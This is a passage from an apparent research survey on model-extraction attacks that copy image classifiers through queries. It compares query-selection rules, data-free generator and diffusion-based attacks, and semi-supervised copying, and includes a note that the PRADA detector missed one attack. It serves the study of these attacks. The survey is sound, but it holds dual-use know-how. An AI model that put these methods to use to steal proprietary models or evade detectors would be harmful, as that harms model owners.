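Selection helped far more with one victim that the published results leave out, a classifier of small pictures of clothing. It appears in an earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks by leveraging public data* (2019). The combination beat random sampling by 9 to 14 points at every budget. With 20,000 queries, it reached 83.2% fidelity, compared with 69.3% for random sampling and 84.2% for sending the whole pool. The benefit of selection evidently depends heavily on the task, and the published averages may understate it.

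Other choices usually mattered more than the selection rule. When the victim returned soft labels instead of hard ones, fidelity with 10,000 queries rose from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs. For images, the contents of the pool mattered most. With 100,000 queries of uniform noise, fidelity was 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 20.6% on digits. Copies were also consistently worse when the pool was CIFAR-10, whose pictures are less varied than ImageNet's. Using twenty batches instead of ten, with the same total number of queries, raised fidelity by less than a percentage point.

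The selection rules gave no consistent advantage in making adversarial examples that transfer to the victim. On digits, 59.6% of the examples made with the DeepFool copy transferred, compared with 49.8% for the random copy. On CIFAR-10, the random copy did best, at 85.8%, and on traffic signs all the copies were within half a percentage point of one another. Because all the queries are natural photographs, the PRADA detector described earlier did not detect the attack even after 30,000 queries.

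### Later attacks and their random baselines

Entropy and k-center both depend on the predictions of a single copy, which may be wrong in ways peculiar to that network. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Army of Thieves*, trained five copies with different designs on the same answers and used them together to choose the next queries. They tried two rules:

- Consensus entropy averages the five lists of probabilities and takes the entropy of the average.
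- Label disagreement counts only the five top labels. If four copies answer "ship" and one answers "truck", the vote shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the attacker takes the entropy of those shares. It is zero when all five agree.

The four victims were ResNet-34 classifiers that returned hard labels. The attacker had 1.2 million ImageNet pictures and could send 30,000 of them as queries. All five copies started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and one copy was also a ResNet-34. The table gives fidelity.

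| Selection rule and copy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 256 objects | 200 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one ResNet-34 | 76.9% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 36.9% |
| Entropy, one ResNet-34 | 75.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| k-center, one ResNet-34 | 75.7% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Consensus entropy, five copies voting | 83.0% | 49.9% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| Label disagreement, five copies voting | 83.8% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 36.5% |

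Random sampling beat ActiveThief's entropy rule on all four victim models and roughly tied with k-center on three. The five copies did better in all but one case, but they differed from the random baseline both in how the attacker chose the queries and in having five networks vote on the final answer.

The ensemble's own ResNet-34 helps to separate the two effects, because it learned from the queries that the five copies chose but was tested alone. Its best fidelity was 75.3%, 44.4%, 61.9% and 39.2%, which is 1.6 points below random sampling on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 2.3 points above it on the other three. Most of the ensemble's advantage on the first three victims therefore seems to come from having more and better networks. On CIFAR-10, a single EfficientNet from the ensemble reached 87.1%, higher than the five voting together. A fairer baseline would be the same five networks trained on random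 queries, which the paper does not report.

Only 54.8% of the adversarial examples made with the EfficientNet copy fooled the victim, compared with 97.6% for the ResNet-34 copy. Jindal and colleagues conclude that the EfficientNet's predictions are similar to the victim's but its decision boundaries are in different places.

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, report much larger gains from selection. Their attacker applies three filters in a row:

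1. Keep the pool inputs with the highest entropy.
2. Calculate how each input would have to change to alter its entropy the fastest, group the inputs by these directions, and keep those nearest the centers of the groups. This removes near-duplicates.
3. Find the inputs already sent on which copy and victim disagree most, and send the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

The third filter uses the victim's earlier answers directly, unlike any of ActiveThief's rules. The comparison is also strict, because Karmakar and Basu compare their method with the best of five alternatives: random sampling, entropy, margin, least confidence (the lowest top probability) and k-center.

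| Victim | Pool | Queries | Accuracy of copy, Marich | Accuracy of copy, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 74.0% | 52.6% |
| Digits, convolutional network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet | 8,429 | 56.1% | 40.7% |
| News topics, BERT (a language model) | Other news articles | 1,070 | 87.0% | 76.4% |

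These budgets are smaller than ActiveThief's, which may be part of the explanation. Karmakar and Basu left out ActiveThief itself because, they said, it needs the victim's full list of probabilities. That is a misreading, since Pal and colleagues used only hard labels in their main experiments. Still, two of ActiveThief's rules are among the five rivals.

### Random sampling in ordinary active learning

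Active learning was meant to save on human labels, but when people use it for that purpose with deep networks, the gains are often small and unreliable. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) compared random sampling with selection rules based on uncertainty, diversity and a committee of networks. For each method, they drew five different seed sets and trained five times on each, giving 25 runs. No method differed significantly from random sampling on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 1 to 2.5 points, so a rule no better than random sampling could look better in a single run.

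Munjal and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make other methods look better than they are. Two earlier studies had reported random-sampling results on CIFAR-10 that differed by 13 points under identical settings. When Munjal and colleagues trained their networks with better safeguards against overfitting, every method improved, including random sampling, and the differences between methods became negligible.

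In a more recent comparison, *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) reported more favorable results for active learning. They repeated each experiment 20 times on three image datasets. Active learning alone improved average accuracy by 1% to 4% over random sampling, while data augmentation and pre-training improved it by up to 60%. Some selection rules, including margin, still gave a statistically significant gain when combined with the best augmentation and pre-training. K-center selection, the most dependable of ActiveThief's rules, did not consistently beat random sampling in these experiments.

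The ranking of the rules also changes from one task to another. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a comparison of seven rules for choosing which environmental sound recordings to label, in which margin was the only rule that never beat random sampling. The paper recommends that any claimed gain at least be measured against repeated random baselines.

In most of these experiments, the pool contains only pictures of the classes the network has to learn, whereas an attacker's public pool may contain mostly irrelevant pictures. Random sampling wastes more queries in such a pool, so a good selection rule can improve on it more. A bad rule can also do more damage, because it may prefer the irrelevant pictures.

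### Why the scores can mislead

#### The early copy is weak

The attacker first ranks the pool with a copy trained on very few of the victim's answers. In ActiveThief with a budget of 10,000 queries, the first copy is trained on only 1,000 seed labels, so its decision boundary may differ greatly from the victim's. Jindal and colleagues say this is why earlier attacks need many queries before selection starts to help, and that the problem gets worse as the copy gets more complex.

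*Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) found the same pattern with even fewer samples when training networks to estimate properties of blood flow. Random sampling gave the largest improvement in the first four rounds, with 4 to 32 training samples. With 64 and 128 samples, the selection rules did significantly better. At the start, uncertainty is a less reliable criterion than diversity. In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), diversity did best at one stage of training before uncertainty rules overtook it, and a method that combined the two kept up with whichever was doing better.

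More queries do not always solve this, because the early choices use up part of the query budget. An attacker could make the seed set larger, but then more of the queries are chosen at random.

#### The batch repeats itself

Entropy, margin and DeepFool score each input separately. If 50 pictures of the same beach all have high entropy, the attacker sends all 50, although training the copy on the victim's answer to the first would have resolved its uncertainty about most of the others. Sending one picture at a time would avoid this, but the attacker would have to retrain the copy and rescore the pool after every query.

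K-center avoids some repetition because the attacker updates the distances after each pick. In ActiveThief, adding it to DeepFool improved on DeepFool alone in 10 of 15 experiments. The effect was larger in *Army of Thieves*, where adding k-center to consensus entropy raised fidelity by 4.7 points on objects and 8.5 points on birds, with the same five networks and budget. These gains are the paper's clearest evidence that the choice of queries matters, but adding k-center made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

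Always picking the input farthest from the others tends to select outliers. Measuring distance on probabilities also treats two very different pictures as identical if the copy gives them the same probabilities.

#### Uncertain inputs may be irrelevant

High entropy may only mean that a picture has nothing to do with the task, as with the mixed pools in Knockoff Nets. *Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for human labeling, where a pool contains classes that the network does not need to learn. Uncertainty rules choose too many pictures from these classes because they look ambiguous, and diversity rules do so because they look new. Picking only familiar-looking pictures avoids irrelevant ones, but the network may have mastered the familiar ones already, as *Bidirectional Uncertainty-Based Active Learning for Open-Set Annotation* (Zong, Wang and colleagues,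 2024) points out.

Irrelevant pictures should be less of a problem for copying than for human labeling, because a person marks them "unknown", while the victim's labels for them are still useful to the attacker. An experiment in *Revisiting Unknowns* indirectly supports this. A network had to learn 40 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on those 40 improved when it also trained on pictures from the other 60 with their true labels. Putting all 60 into a single "unknown" class sometimes lowered its accuracy. The comparison is loose, since the victim's labels for irrelevant pictures are not true labels.

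Another response is to change the pool. *ShrewdAttack* (2023) criticizes ActiveThief for using one general collection against every victim and sending many unnecessary pictures. Its attacker searches the web for pictures related to the task, groups similar ones to avoid duplicates, and sends only those on which the copy has low confidence. The attacker then trains the copy only on answers in which the victim has high confidence, which discards pictures that neither model classifies confidently. The attack also adds pre-training and uses unsent pictures in training, so its results do not show how much the selection contributes.

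### Choosing queries before training a copy

The attacker can avoid relying on a weak early copy by choosing all the queries without one. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*. Graph neural networks classify items in a network using both the items' own features and their links. For example, an item might be a researcher linked to co-authors, and its label the researcher's field.

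The attacker first runs every item through an encoder, a network that turns the item and its links into a list of numbers $h_i$. With a budget of $B$, the attacker uses the k-means algorithm to sort the items into $B$ clusters so as to make

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - c(i) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $c(i)$ is the center of the cluster that contains item $i$. The attacker then sends the item closest to each center and trains a small classifier on the victim's hard labels. K-means and k-center both aim for variety, but a cluster center lies among many similar items, while k-center looks for the item least like the rest.

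With 100 queries, this difference was decisive. The table gives the accuracy of copies of two classifiers of researchers, averaged over three runs.

| Selection rule | Physics (victim 96.0%) | Computer science (victim 93.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Herding (matches the average of the pool) | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| Margin | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| k-center | 77.3% | 54.5% |
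| Entropy | 56.4% | 57.9% |

K-means beat random sampling by 4 to 5 points. Entropy and k-center did far worse than random sampling, in one case by almost 30 points. So an attacker with very few queries can get much worse results than random sampling would give by concentrating on unusual or ambiguous items.

The encoder in these experiments had random weights and no training. This works because even an untrained graph network mixes each item's features with those of its neighbors, so similar items get similar numbers. For three smaller networks of linked research papers, Podhajski and colleagues trained the encoder on the attacker's data by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. With 10 queries and one common design for the copy, k-means raised accuracy from 52.7% to 57.7% on the first network, from 63.3% to 65.6% on the second and from 69.1% to 69.9% on the third. The last difference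 is well within the variation between runs.

The attacker's items came from the same dataset as the victim's training data, so every item in the pool was relevant. K-means would be riskier with a general photo collection, where many clusters might consist of irrelevant images, such as kitchens and trucks.

Part of the advantage comes from covering the victim's classes. A random draw of 10 or 20 items can easily miss a class, and the copy then has no example of that label to learn from. On the computer science network, k-means covered more classes than random sampling at small budgets, averaged over 100 runs. Both methods covered every class at larger budgets. Podhajski and colleagues found that selection helped most when there were the fewest queries.

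## Generated queries when the attacker has no data

K-means, like every other selection rule, needs a pool to select from. An attacker with no images can send noise, but noise rarely works on classifiers of photographs. The attacker can instead train a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image, and use the victim's outputs to teach it to produce useful queries.

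In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) first measured how much a copy's accuracy depends on the pool of query images, to show why an attacker might need generated queries. Their victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy that returned soft labels. Queries from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable models are often those whose training data is hardest to match, so an attacker may not find a pool as suitable as CIFAR-100.

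### Training a generator to find disagreement

Their attack trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ makes images on which the copy and the victim disagree, while the copy $C$ learns to agree with the victim on those images. If $v_k(x)$ and $c_k(x)$ are the logits that the victim and the copy give to class $k$, the objective is

$$\min_C \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_k \big|\, v_k(G(z)) - c_k(G(z)) \,\big|\right],$$

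where $z$ is the list of random numbers and $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over many such lists. The attacker alternates between the two sides:

1. The attacker generates a batch of images, measures the disagreement on them, and adjusts the generator to increase it.
2. The attacker generates new images, sends them to the victim, and adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement.
3. The attacker repeats both steps until the query budget runs out.

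The copy learns little from an image on which the two networks already agree. Once the copy has corrected a mistake, more images of that kind no longer raise the generator's objective, so training shifts the generator toward other images the copy gets wrong. The objective does not measure whether the images look like photographs.

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presents nearly the same attack, developed at about the same time. It measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, where $p_k$ are the victim's probabilities and $q_k$ are the copy's. Truong and colleagues found that the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the copy improves, which leaves the generator little to learn from. With 20 million queries, their copy was 76.7% accurate using KL divergence and 88.1% accurate using the difference between logits.

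An attacker can nearly recover the logits from a victim that returns only soft labels. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Subtracting the average of the logarithms removes this constant and gives the original logits if they average zero, as they very nearly did in the three networks that Truong and colleagues checked. Without this correction, accuracy fell to 73.2%.

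### What the victim's gradient costs

To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker can calculate the copy's part of this gradient, but the victim's part depends on hidden parameters. Both attacks therefore estimate it by sending a second, almost identical image. If $L(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\epsilon$ is a small step, the estimate is

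$$\hat g = d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u .$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can average the estimate over $m$ directions to make it more accurate. Estimating the gradient for the generator's millions of parameters would take far more queries, so the attacker estimates it only for the image and calculates the rest exactly.

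Estimating the gradient along $m$ directions takes $m+1$ queries per generated image. In both papers, the attacker uses five queries to train the copy for every generated image used to adjust the generator. Gradient estimation therefore takes 11 of every 16 queries with ten directions, and 2 of every 7 with one direction.

The gradient estimate can be very crude. Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries when they used one random direction for each estimate, but needed 20 million with ten. A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but the estimate still shows which way along that direction the disagreement rises. When they randomly reversed the estimate's sign half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, got a worse copy with one direction than with ten when they used 20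 million queries on CIFAR-10.

Truong and colleagues raised their copy's accuracy only from 88.1% to 89.9% by going from 20 million queries, which would cost at least \$20,000, to 30 million. Kariyappa and colleagues report that their method, MAZE, reached 89.85% after 30 million queries to a victim with 92.3% accuracy. However, Truong and colleagues got no more than 45.6% with 20 million queries when they tried to reproduce MAZE without its code, which Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share. Truong and colleagues also say that their own results can be sensitive to the training settings and that their budgets exclude the queries used to tune those settings, which a real attacker would have to pay for.

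Even a loosely related pool of images can make better use of queries than a generator. Kariyappa and colleagues copied the same CIFAR-10 victim by sending it the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-100, and got 82.6% accuracy. MAZE did 7 points better but used 600 times as many queries. On traffic signs, CIFAR-10 pictures gave a slightly better copy than MAZE's 30 million generated images, 89.9% against 88.3%. MAZE did much better only when the pool was a poor match, as when the attacker sent handwritten digits to a clothing classifier (82.9% for MAZE against 47.3% for the digits).

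### When the victim returns only hard labels

With hard labels, the gradient estimate usually fails. Unless an image lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, a tiny step does not change its top class, so the second query provides no information about the victim's gradient.

Rounding can also erase the small changes the attack makes to an image. On a scale from −1 to 1, a step of length 0.001 spread over 3,072 pixel values changes each one by about 0.00002. Neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.008 apart, so the file cannot record the change. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the attack by Truong and colleagues on two victims with hard labels and got near-random results, which they blame on this rounding. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached only 23.7% accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with the victim's 93.8%.

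Later attacks avoid estimating the victim's gradient. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, train two copies, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and have the generator look for images on which the copies disagree with each other. This works because

$$\lVert C_1(x) - C_2(x) \rVert \le \lVert C_1(x) - V(x) \rVert + \lVert C_2(x) - V(x) \rVert .$$

If the two copies disagree on an image, at least one must disagree with the victim. The attacker knows the parameters of both copies, so it can adjust the generator without querying the victim, and hard labels are enough to train the copies. But when both copies make the same mistake, they agree, so training doesn't push the generator to make images that would expose the mistake.

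Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, trained a generator to imitate a reference set of images instead of looking for disagreement. The generator also learns to make images that the copy spreads evenly over the classes. The attacker gets this even spread by maximizing the entropy of the copy's average probabilities over a batch of images, which raised accuracy by about 6 points.

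The reference set can be 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds, or real photographs from CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to the victim's task. The table gives the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier whose own accuracy was 95.6%.

| Reference set | Hard labels, 8 million queries | Soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |
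| Photographs from 10 unrelated classes | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Photographs from 40 unrelated classes | 92.1% | 94.0% |

The two columns differ in budget as well as in the form of the answer, so hard labels alone do not explain the gap between them. Still, 84.5% was a large advance over an earlier hard-label method, which had reached 50.2% on a similar victim with 4 billion queries.

Within each column, photographs helped only when they were varied. Photographs from ten classes did no better than drawn shapes, while photographs from forty classes added 7.6 points with hard labels. Variety mattered even more for a victim with 100 classes and 78.5% accuracy. With hard labels and about 10 million queries, the copy reached 43.6% using shapes and 72.8% using CIFAR-10 photographs.

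### Generators trained on unrelated photographs

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, had already built an attack around real but unrelated images. The attacker trains a generator on them before sending any queries and does not change it afterward. The victim's answers, which have to be soft labels, guide a search through the generator's inputs:

1. The attacker picks one of the victim's classes and generates 30 images from random inputs.
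2. The attacker sends the images to the victim and keeps the ten inputs whose images come closest to a probability of 1 for that class.
3. The attacker makes 20 slightly altered copies of those inputs, generates new images from them, and repeats the selection up to ten times.
4. The attacker trains the copy on the best image and the victim's answer to it.

A single training image can therefore take up to 230 queries. The search favors images that the victim classifies with high confidence, for much the same reason as the learned policy in Knockoff Nets, but these images need not look like the predicted class to a person. One search started from a picture of a dog and turned its snout into a red stain, and the victim classified the result as a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, with 99.98% confidence.

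The table compares the attack with Knockoff Nets, which uses the unrelated photographs directly as queries. The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy that returned soft labels. The photographs came from CIFAR-100 classes that are not in CIFAR-10.

| Classes of unrelated photographs | Knockoff Nets | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
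| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

Bărbălău and colleagues did not limit the number of queries for either attack. Knockoff Nets ran until the copy stopped improving, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so six classes gave it 3,000 photographs. The generator could keep making new images. The table therefore shows how well each attack can do with the same photographs, but not which is better with the same number of queries. An attacker with a large, varied pool of photographs gains much less from the generator than one with a small pool.

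Both the generator and the search made the copies more accurate. For a classifier of monkey species with 77.4% accuracy, sending photographs of celebrities' faces directly produced a copy with 54.7% accuracy. Images from a generator trained on faces gave 57.3%, and adding the search raised this to 69.4%. For a clothing classifier with 94.2% accuracy, the generator raised the copy's accuracy more than the search did. CIFAR-10 photographs gave 82.9%, generated images gave 87.6%, and generated images with the search gave 90.0%.

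### Pretrained generators as hidden data

An attacker can now use a public image generator instead of training one. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates images from text and was trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompted it with "a photo of a" followed by each of the victim's class names. They trained the copy on the resulting images, then sent some of those images to the victim for hard labels and trained the copy further.

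The CIFAR-10 victim was 93.9% accurate. Before any queries, the attacker's network was an independent classifier trained on synthetic pictures and class names, and it was already 80.6% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% with 5,000 queries and 87.9% with 200,000, so the first 5,000 answers added about 1 point. (One passage of the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which does not fit its other figures.) On CIFAR-100 the victim's answers mattered more, raising accuracy from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000, compared with 79.9% for the victim.

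Shi and colleagues report that with the same 5,000 hard-label queries, MAZE and the attack by Truong and colleagues stayed near 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. This is unsurprising because both methods start from an untrained generator and need soft labels and millions of queries. The comparison mostly measures how much Stable Diffusion's prior training helps.

Class names do not always describe the victim's images well. For example, a satellite photograph of a river looks very different from an ordinary picture of one. *Stealix* therefore starts with one real image per class and searches for a description that produces similar pictures. The attacker generates ten pictures from each description and uses the victim's hard labels to count how many belong to the intended class. The next round builds on the best descriptions. In one case, the starting photograph of a person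 also contained a large dog, and the first description produced only dogs. The search then used the victim's answers to remove the dog from the description.

Zhuang and colleagues allowed 500 queries per class, or 5,000 for each of these two victims. The table gives the copy's accuracy.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 (victim 93.8%) | Satellite images (98.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated real images | 24.4% | 40.1% |
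| Generated from class names | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Generated by Stealix | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Victim's own training images | 76.7% | 95.6% |

The unrelated images for CIFAR-10 were satellite pictures, a narrow and unusually poor pool, so the top row understates what random photographs can do. The bottom row is more informative and shows that, at the same budget, real in-distribution images were 27 to 30 points better than the best generated ones.

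The 27.4% for class names is also far below the 81.5% that Shi and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 with the same number of hard-label queries and almost the same descriptions. This may be partly because they also trained on generated pictures that they never sent to the victim, using the class names as labels. Differences in training could matter too.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches Stable Diffusion's internal image space for pictures the victim is uncertain about. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, it reports 41.5% fidelity after 2,000 queries (35.4% for Knockoff Nets), 68.9% after 10,000 (55.2%) and 83.1% after 100,000 (79.2%). These results need caution because the search maximizes the entropy of the victim's answer, which is always zero for a hard label, so the search should have nothing to guide it in this setting. The paper also reports 62.3% fidelity after 10,000 hard-label queries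 for the attack by Truong and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the chance-level accuracy that Shi and colleagues found at 5,000.

Thesia and Suthar call their attack data-free because the attacker has no in-distribution images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also lists attacks built on diffusion models as data-free, and Oliynyk and colleagues use the term for the diffusion-generated query set in their 2025 experiments. Beetham and colleagues apply a much stricter standard, under which even the drawn shapes used by Sanyal and colleagues violate the data-free setting. The stricter standard makes more sense here, since an attacker with Stable Diffusion can request pictures of almost any common object by name, even without having a single photograph.

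The distinction matters most for specialized models, where attackers are most likely to lack data. Zhuang and colleagues report that medical images remain difficult when the generator has learned little about the field. A generator trained from scratch doesn't depend on such prior learning, but the good results for this approach come from small pictures of digits, clothing, traffic signs and everyday objects, which are all easy to find.

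## The attacker's own unlabeled data

Some attackers have plenty of relevant images and do not need to generate any. A clinic may hold thousands of scans that no doctor has labeled, and a company may have more product photographs than it can afford to label. In most of the attacks described so far, such an attacker would send some of the images to the victim, train the copy on the answers and leave the rest unused. But the unsent images can improve the copy too, because they show what typical inputs look like and which ones resemble each other. Training on a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled ones is called semi-supervised learning.

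### Guessing rotations

Jagielski and colleagues tried two semi-supervised methods. One also trains the copy to predict how far a picture has been rotated, a task whose correct answers are known without any labeling.

1. The attacker sends some of the images to the victim and keeps the answers.
2. The attacker makes four versions of each unsent image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
3. The attacker gives the copy two output layers that share all the earlier layers. One predicts the victim's answer and the other predicts the rotation.
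4. The attacker trains the copy on both tasks together, using the sent images for the victim's answers and the unsent images for the rotations.

For $N$ unsent images, the rotation loss is

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \log r_j\big(R_j(x_i)\big),$$

where $R_j(x_i)$ is image $x_i$ in the $j$-th rotation and $r_j$ is the probability that the copy gives to that rotation. To tell that a sparrow is upside down, a network needs features that respond to heads, feet and branches, and some of these features also help to tell species apart.

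The victim was a very large classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet, its first guess was right 84.2% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right class 97.2% of the time. The attacker held the 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures, treated them as unlabeled and sent 10% of them to the victim for soft labels. The table gives the top-five accuracy of the copy and, for comparison, of copies trained on ImageNet's true labels.

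| Training data for the copy | 50-layer copy | 200-layer copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the images, true labels | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| 10% of the images, true labels, plus rotations | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| 10% of the images, victim's labels | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| 10% of the images, victim's labels, plus rotations | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| All the images, victim's labels | 93.0% | 94.3% |

For copies trained on the victim's labels, the rotation task added 1.4 points to the larger one and almost nothing to the smaller one. Sending the victim all the images instead of a tenth of them added about 10 points to each. On ImageNet, unsent images therefore helped much less than queries did.

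### MixMatch

The other method, MixMatch, did far better on easier tasks. Berthelot and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for ordinary semi-supervised learning. It uses the half-trained copy to guess labels for the unsent images, and repeats these steps for every batch:

1. The attacker takes some images that the victim has labeled and an equal number of unsent ones.
2. The attacker shifts and flips the images at random, making one version of each labeled image and two of each unsent image.
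3. The copy classifies both versions of an unsent image. The average of the two lists of probabilities, $\bar q$, is the first guess at its label.
4. The attacker sharpens the guess, which makes high probabilities higher and low ones lower:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{\bar q_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar q_j^{\,1/T}} .$$

5. The attacker pairs each image with another at random and blends the two, using a random weight $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1. The labels get the same blend:

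$$x' = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad y' = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b .$$

6. The attacker trains the copy on the blends. Blends that are mainly a labeled image use the usual cross-entropy loss. Those that are mainly an unsent image use the squared difference between probabilities, which penalizes the copy less when a guess is badly wrong.

Suppose the copy gives one version of a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for sparrow, 0.3 for finch and 0.1 for wren, and gives the other version 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The averages are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. With the usual setting, $T = 0.5$, sharpening squares these averages and rescales them so they add up to 1, which gives about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02.

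These steps push the copy to keep the same answer when an image shifts slightly and to make confident predictions on typical images. Both effects tend to move the decision boundary into parts of the input space with few images. The guesses are unreliable at first, so their weight in the loss starts near zero and grows during training.

Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The attacker had the victim's whole training set without its labels, 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

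| Victim and training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (victim 95.75%), sent images only | 53.35%, 53.61% | 73.47%, 73.96% | 86.51%, 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98%, 88.79% | 90.63%, 91.39% | 93.29%, 93.99% |
| House numbers (97.36%), sent images only | 79.25%, 79.48% | 89.47%, 89.87% | 94.25%, 94.71% |
| House numbers, MixMatch | 95.82%, 96.38% | 96.87%, 97.45% | 97.07%, 97.61% |

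For both victims, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. On CIFAR-10, the 250-query copy was also about as accurate as the one Truong and colleagues made with 20 million generated queries.

But very few attackers have the victim's own training images. A network usually classifies the images it was trained on almost perfectly, so the victim's answers here must have been nearly identical to the true labels. The experiment is therefore very close to ordinary semi-supervised learning, and someone who paid people to label 250 of the images should get about the same result without querying the victim.

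Even the victim's complete training set does not produce a perfect copy. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues took a clothing classifier that was about 90% accurate and trained copies on its exact training images. Copies that shared only this data with the victim agreed with it on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of noise images. When the copies also started from the same random weights and saw the images in the same order, agreement on test images rose only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic.

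### Unsent images from another source

Lee, Han and Lee's *SwiftThief* (2024) tested semi-supervised attacks in which the attacker had ImageNet pictures but none of the victim's data. The attacker made 30,000 soft-label queries and trained copies from random starting weights. The paper compared MixMatch, its own method and the method in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which trains the copy's early layers on the pool before sending any queries. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

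| Attack | Digits | House numbers | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the victim itself) | 98.5% | 94.8% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Knockoff Nets (sent images only) | 74.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| MixMatch | 61.3% | 75.3% | 73.8% | 71.3% | 59.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 54.0% | 71.7% | 53.8% | 73.7% | 71.7% |
| SwiftThief | 95.5% | 88.3% | 94.2% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

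MixMatch raised accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles are common in ImageNet. It made little difference on house numbers and traffic signs, and lowered accuracy on digits and satellite images. A likely reason is that the copy has to predict how a digit classifier would label a picture of a dog, and the classifier may assign different digits to similar pictures of dogs.

SwiftThief uses the pictures the attacker hasn't sent to the victim, without guessing the victim's answers. In a method called contrastive learning, the attacker makes two altered versions of each picture, perhaps by cropping it and changing its colors, and trains the copy to produce similar features for both. For pictures that were sent, the attacker also trains the copy to produce closer features for two pictures when the victim gave them similar probabilities.

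Lee, Han and Lee added the parts of their method one at a time and averaged accuracy over the five victims. Contrastive learning on the sent pictures raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.6%, and including the unsent pictures added almost 6 points, bringing it to 85.5%. A term that prevents overfitting on rare classes raised it to 86.8%. A new rule for choosing queries, which favors classes the victim has rarely predicted, added a little over 1 point, bringing it to 88.1%.

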